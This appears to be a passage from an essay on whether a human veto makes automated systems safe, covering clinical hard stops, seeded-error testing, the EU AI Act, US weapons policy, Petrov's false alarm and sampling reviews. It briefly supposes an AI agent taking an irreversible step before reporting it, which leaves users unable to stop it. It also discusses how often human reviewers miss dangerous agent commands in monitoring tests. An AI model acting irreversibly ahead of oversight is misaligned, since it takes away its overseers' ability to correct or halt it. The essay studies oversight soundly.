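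The near-hard stop appeared 194 times, and clinicians dropped 111 of those orders. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26. The difference is about 85 orders, against four known delays, or one delay for every 21 extra orders dropped. With only four delays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 per cent of alerts.

Whether the hard stop did more good than harm depends on how many serious bleeds the 85 changes prevented, which the response rate doesn't measure. The response rate also counts every dropped order as a success, although some of these patients needed both drugs. The hard stop led doctors to ignore fewer valid warnings (called false overrides in research on clinical alerts), but also to accept some warnings they should have rejected. A stricter threshold for overriding produces both effects, and the trial gives no evidence that doctors got better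 at telling which patients needed both drugs.

Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops elsewhere have kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. A hard stop therefore makes most sense for orders that are almost never right and can safely wait, and it is riskiest in emergency care.

### Seeded errors

To find out whether any of these remedies has raised the catch rate, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong. It can insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject. Anthropic did this when it planted one dangerous command in each tester's coding session.

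A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. Let *m* be the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the seeded errors are independent, the chance that reviewers catch all *n* of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

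| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Reviewers who miss one error in ten would still catch all 30 seeded errors about 4 per cent of the time. If reviewers miss one of the 30, the upper bound on their miss rate rises to about 15 per cent. An air-defence unit that ran 30 such tests a year would need 100 years without a miss to show that its crews missed no more than one false track in a thousand.

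The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty versions of the same mistyped dose amount to little more than one test, because a reviewer who spots the first will probably spot the rest. Testing a reviewer on thirty errors in one quiet morning is weak evidence of how they will perform at the end of a night shift. A perfect score also doesn't measure how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejected.

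Seeded errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Their designers tend to think of mistakes they already know about, such as a tenfold overdose or a command that deletes a database. Copies of past errors are more realistic, but they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The kinds nobody has noticed are missing from the test and may be the hardest to catch.

The frequency of errors also matters. If a machine errs once in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer handles 200 a day, the reviewer meets a real error about once every five working days and would take 150 working days to meet 30. Planting an error in one recommendation in 100 produces 30 tests in 15 working days, but the reviewer then meets errors eleven times as often as before and may be more vigilant than in normal work.

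Reviewers who know about the tests may also behave differently. They may be more careful, which is welcome if the tests never stop, or they may learn to recognise the seeded errors and catch those without catching real ones. Auditors can check whether real errors are being missed by examining a sample of accepted recommendations. Ongoing tests can also train reviewers, provided that someone tells them afterwards what they missed, because the tests expose them to failures they would otherwise meet too rarely to learn from.

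The organisation must also make sure that a missed test does no harm. A hospital, for example, would have to block a seeded overdose before it reached a patient. On a live air-defence screen, a crew might launch at a seeded track, or mistake a real missile for another test and let it through. Seeded tracks are safe only in exercises, where crews already know that no real aircraft or missile is involved.

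## Does a human veto make an automated system safe?

People who call a system safe because a human can veto its decisions seldom set out the argument in full. It needs at least five premises:

1. The person can stop the machine's action.
2. The person has enough time to decide.
3. The person has information that does not come from the machine.
4. The person can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.
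5. The person is free to act on that judgement.

The conclusion is that the veto reduces harm.

Most systems satisfy the first premise, because they have a working control. But if an AI agent takes an irreversible step before reporting it, the user can't stop it. Fewer systems give the operator enough time to use the control. The tactical director whom an Army board blamed for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 had less than ten seconds to abort the engagement. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that speakers at a Washington hearing that September feared people would also have too little time to check AI-proposed targets.

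The Allegheny hotline staff could recognize wrong scores because they had independent information in a family's records. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent information. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had case files and full authority, yet most of their overrides were no better than random, so the fourth premise can fail even when the others hold. The hotline staff were not entirely free to act, since they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a mandatory flag. Patriot crews could refuse to fire, but they had learned in training to trust the system.

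These premises are matters of degree. Nobody has perfect information or unlimited time, and a reviewer who catches some errors may also reject some good recommendations. The veto reduces harm only if the errors it catches outweigh what it costs. As before, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* the catch rate, *f* the false override rate, *F* the loss from following a wrong recommendation and *J* the loss from rejecting a right one. Let *C* be the average cost of reviewing one recommendation, including any delay. The veto is worth having when

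e·h·F > (1 − e)·f·J + C

By this test, even a poor reviewer can be worthwhile. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations and each review takes a minute. Suppose also that the reviewer never rejects a good recommendation and catches 13.6 per cent of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. Catching one error would take about 1,225 hours of review, or seven months of full-time work. That much work is easily justified if it prevents a death, but not if it only keeps a draft report from being spoiled.

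### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers most of these premises but sets no minimum time for a decision. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

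Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires the supplier to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the machine too much. Awareness alone is weak protection, since briefings and instructions have had only limited success against the bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. National Law Review reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it will not govern the approval of targets in war.

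Once the duties in the EU AI Act apply, a supplier will have to show that people can override its system, but Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show that they override it correctly. Article 15 does require suppliers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital could therefore learn how often its software is wrong without anyone having measured how often doctors notice the errors.

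The word "effectively" could be read more strictly, so that a system people cannot oversee well in practice breaks the rule. Much will depend on the technical standards that suppliers can follow to show compliance. These could require tests with seeded errors, or accept a stop button and a training course as sufficient. Data Protection Report notes that the postponement gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish the standards.

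Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. If both look at the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistakes, and the second person then adds much less. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but they are only a rough comparison because they shared one task instead of checking separately.

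### The American rule for weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had revised the directive without clearing up ambiguities in the 2012 version. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that it need not involve manual control. On that reading, a commander who decides when and where to switch on an automatic defence system may satisfy the directive even if nobody can veto individual shots.

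The directive requires evidence, but mostly about the weapon. The Department of Defense must verify the hardware and software, test the system under realistic conditions, and establish training and tactics for it. A realistic test with an ordinary crew could measure how often the crew rejects false targets, but the directive doesn't set a minimum rate. Tests also don't help if nobody tells the crews the results, as happened with Patriot before 2003.

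Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before the military can develop or use them. It is hard to say what this review has achieved, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about it since March 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (DefenseScoop, 2023).

The directive's wording may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

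A revision could also settle what the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. This matters for systems such as Maven, where the decisive error may occur long before anyone fires a weapon.

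Congress has considered more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a draft in June that would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon counted a false track that a crew declined to engage as a near miss, the register would preserve the cases missing from the Patriot record. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and in July the Arms Control Association considered the Senate draft's prospects uncertain.

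For roughly 20 years, air-defence systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and commanders confidently claimed to meet the requirement, even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army built or used these systems. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal power the crew has.

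### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm as well as fail to do good. He surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but Green thinks the evidence mostly shows that they cannot.

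His more original claim is that a policy promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate without correcting its flaws. An agency can then adopt an algorithm that would be hard to defend on its own merits. It can tell critics who call the algorithm inaccurate or unfair that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person.

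In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. It relied on judges to weigh the score properly, which Green doubts they can do.

The cost of false reassurance can be put in numbers. Suppose an agency would accept an error rate of *e* from a machine working alone but tolerates a higher one because a person will check the output. If the person catches a share *h* of the errors, and we ignore false overrides, the check has gained nothing once the machine's error rate reaches

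e / (1 − h)

If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the agency can accept a machine that makes twice as many before the public is worse off. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent, a machine that makes only 16 per cent more errors cancels the benefit. A weak veto is therefore most useful when designers and buyers don't rely on it.

Nobody seems to have compared the algorithms that agencies adopt with and without oversight policies, so how far these policies lower standards is unknown. Green's first claim also looks too sweeping now, because Grimon and Mills estimate that child-protection staff with a risk score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. But those staff could discuss information that the tool lacked, so the trial doesn't support a general rule that any official can oversee an algorithm adequately.

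Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would add delay and expense, and a small county might not be able to pay for the studies. But the agency would have to test the third and fourth premises before anyone relied on them, whereas most existing rules let it assume them.

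### Whether a human decision preserves responsibility

Some defenders of the veto would keep it even if it prevented few errors. They argue that a machine cannot be held responsible for a death, so a person must make the decision and be responsible for it. Similarly, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of the June memorandum, states that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their legal obligations when they use AI.

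Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain why a veto alone cannot secure this. They hold that oversight exists to reduce risk, and that a person can provide it effectively only under four conditions:

- The person has enough causal power over the system and its effects.
- The person has suitable access to the relevant facts.
- The person has self-control, and so can act on their own decision.
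- The person has fitting intentions, which means wanting to do what the role is for.

The first two conditions overlap with the premises about stopping the action and having information, but the others add self-control and the right intentions. A tired user who approves every prompt by reflex may have the power and the information but lack self-control in this sense. An officer who cares only about meeting the day's strike quota has the wrong intentions, even if alert and well informed.

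Sterz and colleagues also argue that these conditions amount to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone morally responsible just by asking for a signature. An officer who sees a name and an "approve" button, and cannot find out which names are wrong, is not responsible for missing the errors. The officer may still be responsible for agreeing to do the job, and the commander who designed it bears more of the blame.

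Organisations can nevertheless punish someone who could have done little to change the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot tactical director may be an example. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can keep formal responsibility for a decision while the system shapes what they attend to and how confident they feel.

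Making a person clearly responsible for monitoring an automated system also does not always make it safe, because that person may still not pay attention. Tesla's driver-assistance software requires drivers to watch the road, and American law usually holds the driver responsible for a crash. CSET describes a federal investigation that found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The investigators concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

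The argument from responsibility shows that some person should answer for what a machine does, but that person need not be the operator with 15 seconds to object. A commander can answer for switching on an automatic defence, and a hospital's managers can answer for buying software that doctors cannot check. Commanders and managers usually have more time and information than the operator, and more power to change the system.

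### Petrov's false alarm

A veto may also be worth keeping if it prevents even one disaster. The most famous example is from the night of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had only minutes to assess the warning, and he correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

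In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system well and did not fully trust it because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He admitted he had not been certain. He was well placed to judge the warning by the standard of the five premises, because he had evidence from outside the warning system and understood how it could fail.

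Stanislav Petrov's role was narrower than popular accounts suggest. His job was to judge the warning and report it. He could not launch missiles, and he was not stopping a launch already under way. He overrode a classification, and his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have had to make further decisions before any retaliation. They might have concluded without him that the alarm was false, but in the tense autumn of 1983 they might also have believed a report that an attack had begun.

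Petrov also risked less by dismissing a warning than a Patriot crew does. A crew that wrongly dismisses a missile aimed at its own radar may not get a second warning, whereas ground radar should have detected real missiles some minutes after Petrov's warning. Dismissing a true warning would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond, a serious but limited loss, while accepting a false one could have contributed to a nuclear war. In the rule for justified reliance, *F* was far larger than *J*, so Petrov had good reason to reject the warning even if he thought it more likely true than false.

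One success is almost no evidence of how often people in his position would succeed. Even if we treat it as a fair sample of one, it is compatible at the usual 95 per cent level with any catch rate above about 5 per cent. It isn't a fair sample, because people remember it for its good outcome and high stakes. We also can't use it to estimate the false override rate, since an officer who dismissed every warning, and so would have been useless in a real attack, would have made the same report that night.

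Still, Petrov's case shows that a human check on a fast automated warning can be worth having. By the inequality above, a veto that works only occasionally can justify years of tedious shifts if *F* is a nuclear war. This is a weak argument for a veto where errors are common and each does moderate harm, because the average catch rate then matters more than an occasional success.

### What the alternatives give up

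If an organisation cannot rely on someone to reject bad recommendations one by one, it has options besides removing that person. Hawley warns of a "dangerous middle ground" in which machines are not reliable enough to work alone and people are poor at monitoring them. An organisation can get out of this situation by making the machine's task easier, or by giving people work they do better than constant monitoring.

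The simplest change is to slow the process down. A commander can require a second sensor to confirm a target, and a manager can limit how many cases each clerk receives. In air defence, the delay can lead to deaths. A Patriot crew has roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range rocket, so a rule that adds a minute may prevent the crew from firing in time. In offices, delay mostly costs money, so the case for slowing down is much stronger.

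People may fail to question an automated system even when they have plenty of time. CSET cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. Investigators and courts had months or years to ask whether hundreds of postmasters had really stolen money.

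Organisations can also restrict where automation may act. The narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles that the RAF board favoured might have saved the Tornado without requiring more of the Patriot crew, but they would also have left the battery less protected against a type of missile Iraq was not known to have. The Senate committee's draft is stricter and, according to the Arms Control Association, forbids using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such limits also prevent automation from acting in excluded situations where it would have done well.

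In some settings it makes sense to limit the human's veto. Hawley accepts that defence against many ballistic missiles at once requires near-autonomous operation. A commander could allow the automatic mode only during such an attack and require human consent for each shot at other times. Operators would then have no veto over individual shots when the system was firing most often, and the safety of friendly aircraft would depend on the decision to change modes and on keeping those aircraft out of the area.

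Automated checks do not get tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did. But they lack knowledge that nobody has put into the system, such as what a user meant by a vague request. They can also fail together with the system they check. If Eyer's account of the Gettysburg is right, the fault that hid friendly aircraft from the crew also disabled the safeguard that should have blocked the launch. A check that uses a different sensor, or a model trained on different data, is less likely to share the original error, though it usually costs more.

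People can also review a whole plan before the work begins. This focuses their attention on what they know best but gives up control over the details. An agent may depart from the plan, or one command may be disastrous even if the plan is sound, so this kind of review works best when something else limits the damage a single step can do.

The last option is to review a random sample of decisions thoroughly and let the rest go through. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, ten of them wrong, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. Reading all of them leaves 29 seconds for each. If the reviewer catches one error in seven at that pace, they stop about 1.4 errors a day. At ten minutes per case, the reviewer can check 48 cases a day and will see an error about every other day. Sampling therefore stops fewer errors directly, even if the reviewer catches every error in the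 sample.

After 20 working days, the reviewer will have studied 960 cases and found nine or ten errors. That is enough to estimate the machine's error rate at between roughly 0.5 and 2 per cent, and it may also reveal a common cause. If engineers can fix that cause, they may prevent more errors than the hurried reviewer would have caught. Meanwhile, about 95 per cent of the wrong recommendations take effect. A bank screening loan applications can accept that, because it can reopen a refused application and apologise.
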